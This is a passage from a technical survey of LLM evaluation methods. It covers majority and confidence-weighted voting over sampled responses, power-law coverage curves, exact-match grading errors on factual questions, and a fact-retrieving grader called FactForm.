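The study offers some evidence about open answers. On 53% of the MATH problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. So agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, even where thousands of different errors are possible. But the finding that voting doesn't help applies to short yes-or-no answers and shouldn't be extended to every question that nobody can check.

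### Using success rates to check the test

The share of correct responses to a single question is useful even without majority voting. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) use it to make test scores more precise and to find questions with faulty answer keys.

They treat a test as a sample of questions whose success probabilities come from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If a model answers $n$ questions $k$ times each, the variance of its average score is

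$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The two terms correspond to the within-question and between-question variation that Liu separated using pairs of responses. Only the within-question term shrinks as $k$ grows.

Zhang, Cai and Chen collected 50 responses per question from four open models, at temperature 0.7, on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories). The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the gap in points between the best and worst runs, where each run uses one response per question.

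| Test and number of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 12,187 | 46.1% (10.0) | 63.4% (3.9) | 53.0% (1.3) | 36.3% (1.5) |
| GSM8K, 1,319 | 85.6% (18.6) | 95.3% (4.8) | 90.2% (2.3) | 84.9% (3.1) |
| IFEval, 541 | 71.1% (8.3) | 80.2% (5.9) | 71.2% (5.9) | 49.8% (5.6) |
| MuSR, 756 | 29.0% (8.2) | 57.9% (5.4) | 50.9% (8.3) | 50.8% (8.6) |

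A single run can mislead, but two of the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B are too large to be chance. According to the formula, the best and worst of 50 runs should differ by about three points on GSM8K and one point on MMLU-Pro, but they differ by 18.6 and 10.0. Something else probably went wrong in at least one run on each test, and someone with only that run would have had no way to notice.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra responses. For Llama-3.1-8B on MuSR, the formula gives a standard error of 1.65 points with one response per question, 1.15 with five and 1.00 with 50. Even unlimited responses would only reduce it to 0.98, because the test has only 756 questions. Extra responses can also prevent a wrong ranking. On GPQA, Ministral-8B reliably beat Llama-3.1-8B when each model gave several responses per question, but with one response there was a 20% chance that Llama would score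 higher.

To find faulty questions, the method adds a second measurement: how much the responses agree in meaning. A language model groups the responses that imply one another. If $r_c$ is the share of responses in group $c$, the consistency score is

$$S=\sum_c r_c\log r_c.$$

The score is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing and becomes more negative as they spread out. With eight responses in two groups, a split of seven to one gives −0.38 and an even split gives −0.69. Counting the groups would give two in both cases.

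Plotting each question's success rate against this score helps explain why the model fails some questions. If the success rate is low and the responses are scattered, the question is probably hard for the model. If the success rate is low but the responses agree, either the model has a firm misconception or the answer key is wrong.

Zhang, Cai and Chen drew this map for Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K and looked at questions with a success rate of at most 10% and a consistency score of at least −0.8. They read all 18 and found that eight were mislabelled or ambiguous. One asked how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The right answer is 240, but the answer key listed 150, the result of adding four and one instead of four and four. Another asked how many seats a host needs for an event, without making clear whether to count the host's own.

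*Beyond the Singular* cites an estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty. At that rate, a random selection of 18 would contain about one faulty question, so using the map was roughly nine times as efficient as choosing at random. But 5% of the test is about 66 questions, so the map found only around one fault in eight. It may have missed the others because the model gave the faulty key's answer more than 10% of the time, or because its responses varied too much. If the key contains the same mistake that the model usually makes, the question looks easy and the map won't flag it.

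GPQA would benefit from the same kind of check. Ding notes that some of its questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make models look more confidently wrong than they are. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models in that comparison all got the same six of the 46 shared questions wrong. On one of them, the key lists B and all four models chose D. An expert could start by checking these six questions, though the models' agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, since models do share errors.

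## Correct answers that lose the vote

A lucky guess is unlikely when the answer can be any number or expression, so a correct answer among the losing responses suggests that some of the model's reasoning worked.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often a correct answer loses the vote. They gave 30 questions from each of five recent mathematics contests to three open reasoning models: R1-8B (a small model from DeepSeek), GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Each vote used 16 responses. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, while at least one response was right in 87.7%. A correct answer therefore appeared but lost in 9.3% of cases, which made up 43% of the wrong votes (95% interval, 32% to 56%).

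Even a perfect method for choosing among the 16 responses would therefore have corrected fewer than half of the wrong votes. Correcting the rest would have required new responses, which can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Votes corrected and votes spoiled

Ma and Zhang tested a rule for overriding a vote. It collects eight more answers and changes the result only if at least $k$ of them agree on a different answer. They tried thresholds from five to eight and three sources for the extra answers: more reasoning by the same model, the output of Python programs that the model writes, and reasoning by a second model, the helper. In their example, the vote gives 9 but seven of the eight programs return 83, so the answer becomes 83 at any threshold up to seven.

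If the rule corrects $R$ wrong votes and makes $D$ right ones wrong across $N$ cases, accuracy changes by $(R-D)/N$. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Source of the extra answers | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
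| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changes the result, because the new responses have the same tendencies as the old ones. When the vote was wrong, no answer appeared in five or more of the eight new responses in 60% of cases. In another 31%, at least five repeated the wrong answer. At least five agreed on a different answer in only 4.5%.

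With a threshold of five, programs corrected 2.81 votes per 100 cases and spoiled 0.67. With a threshold of six, they corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. The net gains are similar, but users lose correct answers only with the threshold of five. The absence of spoiled votes is weak evidence of safety, because programs changed the result on only eight different questions at the strictest threshold.

Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, running the programs changed 15 votes on five questions and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. When the model instead predicted the output of the same programs, no votes changed.

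The largest gain in the main comparison came from combining R1-8B with Qwen3-30B, which raised R1-8B's accuracy by 14 points to 83.6%. But a vote among just the eight Qwen3-30B responses was right 84.0% of the time, so the 16 responses from R1-8B did not improve the result. Combining GPT-OSS-20B with Qwen3-30B was up to 1.8 points more accurate than using Qwen3-30B alone, a difference within sampling error. Someone with access to a stronger model should probably use it from the start.

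### Weighting votes by confidence

Other methods try to get more out of the responses already collected. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each vote by the model's confidence in the response, which they measured in four ways:

- **Response probability:** the average probability of the tokens in the response, calculated as a geometric mean.
- **Binary rating:** a 0 or 1 that the model writes after its response.
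- **Percentage rating:** a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes after its response.
- **P(True):** the probability that the model assigns to writing 1 when it gives a binary rating.

If response $i$ has answer $a_i$ and confidence score $c_i$, its weight among $m$ responses is

$$\tilde c_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^m \exp(c_j/T)},$$

and the winner is the answer with the highest total weight:

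$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}(a_i=a)\,\tilde c_i.$$

The temperature $T$ here is separate from the sampling temperature. It sets how much confidence counts compared with the number of votes.

Suppose there are five new responses to the question about Henry's bicycle ride. Three answer 40, with confidence scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and two give the right answer, 25, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) At $T=0.5$, the responses for 40 have unscaled weights of 3.3, 2.7 and 2.2, which add up to 8.3 before rounding. The responses for 25 have weights of 6.0 and 5.0, which add up to 11.0, so 25 wins the weighted vote.

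| Temperature $T$ | Weight for 40 | Weight for 25 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 40% | 40 |
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 57% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 25 |

At a very high temperature, the method becomes a plain vote, while near zero the single most confident response decides the result. If that response were wrong, a low temperature could overturn a correct majority in the same way.

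Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models on four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. P(True) worked best. A plain vote needed 18.6 responses on average to match the accuracy that P(True) reached with ten. With the same number of responses, P(True) raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, which is equivalent to an increase from 70% to about 70.8%.

Much of the full method's gain came from close votes. Using confidence only to break ties raised accuracy by 0.7% with ten responses, more than half of that gain. Choosing the most confident response and ignoring the vote lowered accuracy by 4.5%. So the confidence scores carry some information about which responses are right, but much less than the vote does.

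The confidence scores seem to reflect the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students read 90 responses without knowing the scores or the right answers. They found signs of poor reasoning, such as a missing calculation, in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones.

A later study, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), found no reliable benefit from weighting votes. It tested 280 combinations of weighting method, test and model, and none beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted answer was right 56.3% of the time. Even if the plain vote had been wrong every time they differed, weighting would have added only about 0.8 percentage points to accuracy on average.

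The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled about 150,000 pairs of model and question, enough to detect a gain of about 1%. A gain that small could easily go unnoticed in each of 280 separate comparisons. But Althoubi also found that a confidence signal can reverse within the same model: answers with a high probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning mode was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. Reasoning also made wrong answers more likely to match one another, which makes them harder to outvote.

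One way to judge a selection method is by how much of the available improvement it achieves. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) defines this as

$$\eta=\frac{\text{accuracy of the method}-\text{vote accuracy}}{\text{coverage}-\text{vote accuracy}}.$$

A value of 1 means the method always finds the right answer when one is present, and a negative value means it does worse than a plain vote. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for a model trained to state its confidence, with 16 responses to each trivia question. The plain vote was right 78.59% of the time, the weighted vote 79.05%, and the most confident response 77.75%. At least one of the 16 responses was right 87.19% of the time. The weighted vote therefore achieved about 5% of the possible improvement over the plain vote, a value of 0.05, while taking the most confident response gives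 about −0.10.

### Learning to rank answers

Confidence is only one possible clue. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small program on questions with known answers to combine five others:

- the length of the final answer
- its number of votes compared with the leader's
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- whether any step in the reasoning strays from the rest
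- how often separate responses with that answer pass through similar steps

Llama-3.1-8B generated 99 responses per question. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, ranking with 18 responses was more accurate than a plain vote with 99. Ranking with all 99 raised accuracy by a relative 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on questions that require combining several facts, and 3.6% on MATH-500.

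The larger gains on factual questions may come partly from answers that have similar meanings but different wording, which split a plain vote. The approach also needs marked examples of the right kind, since programs trained on factual questions did much worse on mathematics than one trained on mathematics. Even the best results were far below coverage.

### Giving shorter responses more weight

Longer reasoning is more often wrong, perhaps because a model that is stuck keeps writing or because more steps leave more room for mistakes. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, use this to weight votes. They first express each response's length as $l$, the number of standard deviations above or below an average taken from the first question. The weight is then

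$$w(l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_0-w_1l}},$$

with starting values of $w_0=0$ and $w_1=-1$. A response of average length has a weight of 0.5. One standard deviation below the average gives 0.73 and one above gives 0.27, so the shorter response counts 2.7 times as much as the longer one.

The method adjusts $w_0$ and $w_1$ on each question without an answer key. It treats responses that match the plain vote's winner as right and the others as wrong, then fits the curve to their lengths. This can reinforce the plain vote's errors, but the two numbers carry over from question to question, so no single vote determines them.

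Across three sets of models and tests, length weighting averaged 58.9%, 73.7% and 62.4% accuracy, compared with 57.1%, 71.8% and 56.7% for plain voting. Some of the plain-vote figures came from earlier papers, which used different responses, so the comparison is not exact. Length weighting also sometimes did worse. On one 15-problem AIME exam, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 79.4% with length weighting and 93.3% with a plain vote, a difference of about two problems.

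### Why only differences within a question matter

A confidence score can help distinguish easy questions from hard ones and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If every response to an easy question has a confidence of 0.95 and every response to a hard one has 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated because they match the actual chance of being right. But all responses to the same question have equal weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one.

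The formula for the weights shows why. Write each score as $c_i=u+d_i$, where $u$ is the average for the question and $d_i$ is the response's difference from it. Then

$$\frac{e^{(u+d_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(u+d_j)/T}}=\frac{e^{u/T}e^{d_i/T}}{e^{u/T}\sum_j e^{d_j/T}}=\frac{e^{d_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/T}}.$$

The question's average cancels out, and only the differences between its own responses remain.

These differences must also be large enough to overcome the count. If the right answer has $n_r$ responses with an average weight of $\bar w_r$, and the leading wrong answer has $n_w$ with an average of $\bar w_w$, the right answer overtakes it only if

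$$\frac{\bar w_r}{\bar w_w}>\frac{n_w}{n_r}.$$

In the example of Henry's ride, three responses answer 40 and two answer 25, so 25 wins only if its responses have more than 1.5 times the average weight of those for 40. The ratio is 1.4 at $T=1$ and 2.0 at $T=0.5$, so the winner changes from 40 to 25.

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how useful confidence scores are for voting by comparing every right response with every wrong response to the same question and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. P(True) reached 62.3%, response probability 59.0%, the percentage rating 56.1% and the binary rating 52.2%. The binary rating had the smallest calibration error of the four but was the least useful for voting.

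### The probability of the answer letter

Bahuguna found a signal that worked for comparing different questions but not for comparing responses to the same question. He collected a new set of 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and measured the answer-token margin at the point where the model wrote its answer letter. This margin is the natural log probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most likely letter. A margin above 10 means that the chosen letter was more than 22,000 times as likely as the next.

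Across all questions, 82.0% of right responses and 76.2% of wrong ones had a margin above 10, a gap of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Bahuguna then compared right and wrong responses to the same question, using the 186 questions that had both. The average gap was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to 2.2), so he found no sign that the more certain response was more likely to be right.

The two results do not conflict. In the invented example below, right and wrong responses to the same question are equally likely to have a high margin, but high margins are more common on the easy question.

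| | Right responses | With a high margin | Wrong responses | With a high margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hard question | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Both together | 100 | 86 (86%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

The 12-point gap in the last row arises because most of the correct responses are to the easy question. The gap could help someone decide which question to send to an expert, but it can't improve the vote on either question.

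Bahuguna's result also doesn't contradict the gains from P(True). Taubenfeld and colleagues had the model assess a finished response, while Bahuguna measured how strongly the model favored its chosen letter at the end of its reasoning. By then, the reasoning seems to have determined the choice. Even among responses that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the typical margin was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one.

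If so, useful differences are more likely to be in the reasoning. Bahuguna points to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), which cuts a response short and has the model complete it again. In all 20 combinations of model and test, the model returned to its original answer more often when that answer was right. The experiment used reasoning models, however, and nobody has repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA.

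Bahuguna did not test a vote weighted by the margin. A rule that uses only extreme margins, or combines the margin with other clues, might still help. His data also come from a single model.

### Answers too rare to win

Some correct answers are so rare that no plausible weighting of the votes would make them win. They still increase coverage as more responses are sampled, and they explain the shape of the coverage curve.

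If a problem has success probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent responses all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows. But earlier work on repeated sampling found that the average of this chance over a test's problems often falls much more slowly, as a power law proportional to $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of success probabilities across problems.

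Let $f(p)$ describe how common each success probability is among the problems. The share of problems still unsolved after $k$ responses is, on average,

$$1-\text{coverage}(k)=\int_0^1(1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

When the number of responses $k$ is large, almost all the problems that remain unsolved, with no correct response, have a very small success probability $p$. After 100 responses, a problem with a success probability of 10% has only a 0.003% chance of being unsolved. The chance is 37% when $p$ is 1%, and 90% when $p$ is 0.1%.

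Suppose that near zero, $f(p)$ is roughly $c\,p^{b-1}$, where $c$ and $b$ are positive constants. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-pk}$. Substituting $x=pk$ gives

$$\int_0^\infty c\,p^{b-1}e^{-pk}\,dp=c\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty x^{b-1}e^{-x}\,dx=c\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

The last integral, $\Gamma(b)$, doesn't depend on $k$, so the unsolved share falls as $k^{-b}$. (Extending the upper limit from 1 to infinity makes almost no difference when $k$ is large.) Schaeffer and colleagues state the result for the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the unsolved share when that share is small. Conversely, they prove that under mild conditions a power law in $k$ requires a distribution of this form near zero.

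The next table compares three hypothetical tests on which a single response is right 50% of the time. On the first, every problem has a success probability of 50%. On the second, all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, so $b=1$ and the unsolved share is exactly $1/(k+1)$. On the third, most probabilities are near 0 or 1, with $f(p)$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $b=0.5$.

| Responses per problem | Unsolved, all at 50% | Unsolved, evenly spread | Unsolved, mostly near 0 or 1 |
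|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

When the probabilities are spread evenly, sampling ten times as many responses eventually cuts the number of unsolved problems to a tenth. On the test where most probabilities are near 0 or 1, it cuts the number to about a third.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on 128 MATH problems, using existing responses from Pythia, a family of older open models. As attempts increased, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average across problems followed a power law. The distribution of success probabilities across problems also had the predicted tail near zero.

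This makes it possible to forecast coverage from the distribution of success probabilities. But 100 responses can't distinguish a probability of 0.1% from zero, so the forecasting method fits a curve to the measured probabilities and to the number of problems with no right response. On simulated data, its estimates of $b$ had about a tenth of the relative error of estimates from the coverage curve alone.

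A problem with a success probability of exactly zero never adds to coverage. The power law also eventually stops holding on any finite test, because the hardest problem the model can solve comes to account for most of the remaining failures, which then fall exponentially.

High coverage is also weak evidence that anyone can find the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 0.1% of the time and its most common wrong answer 1% of the time. Among 10,000 responses, the right answer is almost certain to appear, but it will get about 10 votes while the wrong answer gets about 100. For the right answer to win a weighted vote, its responses would need more than ten times the average weight of the responses giving that wrong answer.

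A checker, such as a program that verifies a proof, would make those ten responses useful, but only if it rarely accepts wrong ones. If it accepts every right response and 1% of the wrong ones, about 110 responses will pass and only ten will be right. For only one wrong response to pass with those ten, the checker must accept no more than about one wrong response in 10,000.

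## Short factual questions: correct answers marked wrong

A checker that accepts wrong answers limits the gain from sampling many responses. On short factual questions, exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones.

Sometimes a correct answer is marked wrong only because its wording differs from the reference. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote that the video game *Amnesia: The Dark Descent* came out on "September 8, 2010", but the reference was "8 September 2010". Even a looser rule, which accepts any response that contains the reference, rejects this answer.

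The list of reference answers can also be incomplete. When asked what Beijing was previously called, a model answered "Jicheng", an old name for the city, but the benchmark didn't list it. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) describe this case in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*.

Finally, reference answers go out of date. One list of accepted answers for the largest city in Ohio has Cleveland and a misspelling of it, but not Columbus, which is now larger. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives this example and examines how such errors affect later decisions.

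### Rankings that changed when people read the answers

Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries with short reference answers, and collected answers from 12 systems. Two people judged each answer without knowing which system it came from, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows four of the systems. EMDR² and DPR search Wikipedia and were trained to give short answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered without searching any documents.

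| System | Exact match | Rank | Human judgment | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 1 | 73.1% | 2 (tied) |
| DPR | 45.9% | 10 | 58.8% | 12 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 11 | 75.8% | 1 |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 12 | 71.4% | 4 (tied) |

The two versions of InstructGPT took the last two places by exact match, but human judges ranked one first and the other joint fourth. Adding examples to the prompt raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged accuracy by only four. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from answers that were closer in form to the references.

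Across all the systems, exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. Half of these meant the same as a reference answer. Another 20.6% were answers to questions that have many acceptable answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly, and 15.0% were either more specific or less specific than the reference answer.

An LLM judge avoids many of these errors but makes others. When InstructGPT graded the answers it had given without examples in the prompt, it accepted 30 of the 86 that people judged wrong. Many of its wrong answers were long and contained made-up details. These grading errors led it to rank InstructGPT without examples first.

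In the same year, Wang, Cheng and colleagues published EVOUNA, a larger set of human ratings that covers five systems' answers to 3,020 search queries and 1,938 trivia questions. On the search queries, string matching scored FiD, a system that reads retrieved passages, above ChatGPT-3.5 (59.2% to 57.9%), but human raters scored ChatGPT-3.5 higher (73.0% to 68.9%). ChatGPT-3.5 scored lower on string matching despite a more lenient rule: its answers only had to contain a reference answer, while FiD's had to equal one. On the trivia questions, string matching understated every system's accuracy by seven to nine points but ranked all five in the same order as the human raters did.

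EVOUNA's raters compared answers with references, and they kept some references that contained factual errors. Feng and colleagues later checked a sample against the facts and estimated that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in EVOUNA were correct. Only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

### How wrong marks reversed a choice

Evaluators also use marks to interpret a model's stated confidence. That confidence might be 100% for answers that are right 80% of the time, so developers often adjust it before using it to accept or reject answers. Feng and colleagues tested whether marking by exact match leads developers to choose the wrong adjustment.

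Feng and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a small Qwen model questions from three sets, and each model then stated the probability that its answer was correct. They compared this raw confidence with a constant and with two adjustments: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past marks, and isotonic regression, which fits rising steps. For each combination of model and question set, they fitted the rules with exact-match marks on 107 questions in total and picked the best rule on another 48. People then judged the answers to 90 further questions.

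People judged 115 answers correct and 26 wrong. In nearly all of the other 39, the model said it didn't know. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Excluding the other 39, accuracy was therefore 48% by exact match and 82% by human judgment.

The study compared the rules by Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the mark (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The chosen rules scored 0.239 better than raw confidence with exact-match marks, but 0.103 worse (95% interval, 0.033 to 0.166) with human marks on the same answers.

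For example, one correct answer in the study had a probability of 1.00 under raw confidence and 0.72 under the isotonic rule.

| | Squared error, raw confidence | Squared error, isotonic rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark: 1 | 0 | 0.078 | Raw confidence |
| Exact-match mark: 0 | 1 | 0.518 | Isotonic rule |

The isotonic rule goes from 0.078 behind to 0.482 ahead, a shift of 0.56. To generalise this, let $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ be the confidence that rules $a$ and $b$ give to answer $i$, let $Y_i$ be the human mark, and let $s_i$ be the grader's mark. Changing the mark from $Y_i$ to $s_i$ changes rule $a$'s squared error by

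$$(p_{ai}-s_i)^2-(p_{ai}-Y_i)^2=-2p_{ai}(s_i-Y_i)+s_i^2-Y_i^2.$$

The last two terms don't depend on the rule, so they cancel when the same expression for rule $b$ is subtracted. If $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_Y$ are the differences between the two rules' Brier scores under the grader's marks and the human marks, and each answer has weight $w_i$, then

$$\Delta_s-\Delta_Y=-2\sum_i w_i(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i).$$

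For the answer above, this gives $-2\times(0.72-1.00)\times(0-1)=-0.56$, before weighting. A grading error has no effect if both rules give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, marking a correct answer wrong always favours the less confident rule.

Exact match erred on these answers only by rejecting correct ones, so its errors added up instead of cancelling. The total shift was 0.342, which means the chosen rules gave the 48 rejected answers, on average, about 50 percentage points less confidence than the models had stated.

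When accepting an answer required a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers than raw confidence did for every 100 answers, and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, they accepted 28.4 fewer correct answers and 2.8 fewer wrong ones.

The effect was much smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure with 255 new questions, this time choosing one rule for both models and all three question sets. The isotonic rule was 0.121 better than raw confidence by exact match. It was 0.017 worse by human marks, but the interval ran from 0.031 better to 0.060 worse. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, the rule is 0.051 worse by human marks and the interval excludes zero.

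Wrong marks therefore don't always lead to a much worse choice of rule. The identity holds for any data, but the harm from choosing the wrong rule depends on how much the rules differ. On the new questions, the four rules' Brier scores by human marks were all between 0.116 and 0.135, so choosing the wrong one would have done little harm.

### A grader that looks up the facts

Showing an LLM judge the reference list doesn't fix missing or outdated references. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that people judged correct. LLM judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

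Feng and colleagues based a grader called FactForm on this finding. A language model first writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, and a second call turns the results into a short factual note. Neither step uses the answer being graded, so a wrong answer can't influence which evidence the system finds.

The judge then fills in a form with fixed options. It records whether the response commits to one answer, how that answer compares with the references, what the note implies about the answer, and whether the response contains a false statement about what was asked. If neither the references nor the note is enough to decide, the judge uses its own knowledge.

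A program turns the form into a score. A match with a reference earns 1. Otherwise, an answer that the note supports earns 1 and one that it contradicts earns 0, with fixed scores in between for less certain cases. A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is

$$s=0.9B+0.1h,$$

where $B$ is the score from the form and $h$ is the judge's own estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. For the question about Ohio, "Columbus" differs from the references but the note supports it, so $B$ is 1 and the final score rounds to 1.00. An LLM judge that saw only the references gave it 0.

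The main test used 998 EVOUNA answers to questions not used to develop FactForm. People labelled 400 of the answers, including all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges. Feng and colleagues weighted the results to represent the full set. The table compares FactForm with eight other graders on the 384 answers that people labelled correct or wrong. BEM and PEDANTS are small models trained to recognise equivalent answers.

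| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers | Average of the two | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| Contains a reference | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| LLM judge, five levels | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
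| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

The error on correct answers is how far their scores fall below 1 on average, and the error on wrong answers is their average score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

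Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers, compared with 42% in the earlier experiment. Most of the EVOUNA answers come from chatbots that write full sentences, whereas the earlier prompt asked for a concise answer without explanation. FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the LLM judges, but was no better at spotting wrong ones.

FactForm's advantage came from correct answers that the references had missed. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the LLM judge that only says right or wrong had a lower average error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. The note can also mislead FactForm. One system, asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale equates to a gale, answered 9 instead of 8. The note loosely described gales as covering both forces 8 and 9, so FactForm gave the wrong answer a score of 0.98.

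The results also depend on the judge model. The table uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm still ranked answers better than the LLM judges did, but its average error was no lower than theirs on the answers they all scored. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer, though that is only a third of a cent.

It isn't yet clear that better grading leads to a better choice of confidence rule. In both earlier experiments, grading with FactForm led to the same choice as human marks, but Feng and colleagues had used those answers to develop FactForm. On the 998 new answers, FactForm and six other graders led to the isotonic rule, which was slightly worse than the best rule, Platt scaling. Only exact match and word overlap led to a much worse choice, the constant.

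### How wording splits a vote

A better grader can mark the winning answer correctly, but it can't change which answer wins the vote. Different ways of writing the same correct name can still split the vote, as 11/2 and 5.5 did on an algebra problem.

Suppose ten responses name the chair of the committee that drafted India's constitution. The right answer is B. R. Ambedkar, and the reference is his full name, Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar. (The counts are invented.)

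| Answer | Responses |
|---|---|
| Rajendra Prasad | 4 |
| B. R. Ambedkar | 3 |
| Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar | 2 |
| Dr. Ambedkar | 1 |

Six of the ten responses are right, but "Prasad" wins the vote four to three. Exact match accepts only two responses, so it would put the success probability at 20% instead of 60%.

If the normalisation rule kept only surnames, Ambedkar would win by six to four. But it would also merge Theodore and Franklin Roosevelt, so votes for the wrong president would count towards the right one.

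Wording can also cause an error after the vote. If two of the responses for Prasad had been "B. R. Ambedkar" instead, that answer would win with five votes, but exact match would still mark it wrong because the reference spells out the name.

A program can often recognise that two numbers are equal, such as $1/\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3/3$ (an example from *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, 2025), but no such program exists for names and phrases. For a set of questions that require combining several facts, *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) instead counted how many responses contained each shared stretch of text. In the example above, this would find "Ambedkar" in six responses and "Rajendra Prasad" in four.

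In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) measured how wording affects votes among different models. Twenty models answered 578 questions based on several documents, and Kim formed all 1,140 possible groups of three. When any two correct answers were enough to win, the vote beat the group's best model in only seven of these groups. When the two correct answers also had to match after clean-up, it did so in three. With groups of three, the second rule can never be more accurate than the first, but the first isn't a usable voting method because it requires knowing which answers are correct.

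### Grouping answers by meaning

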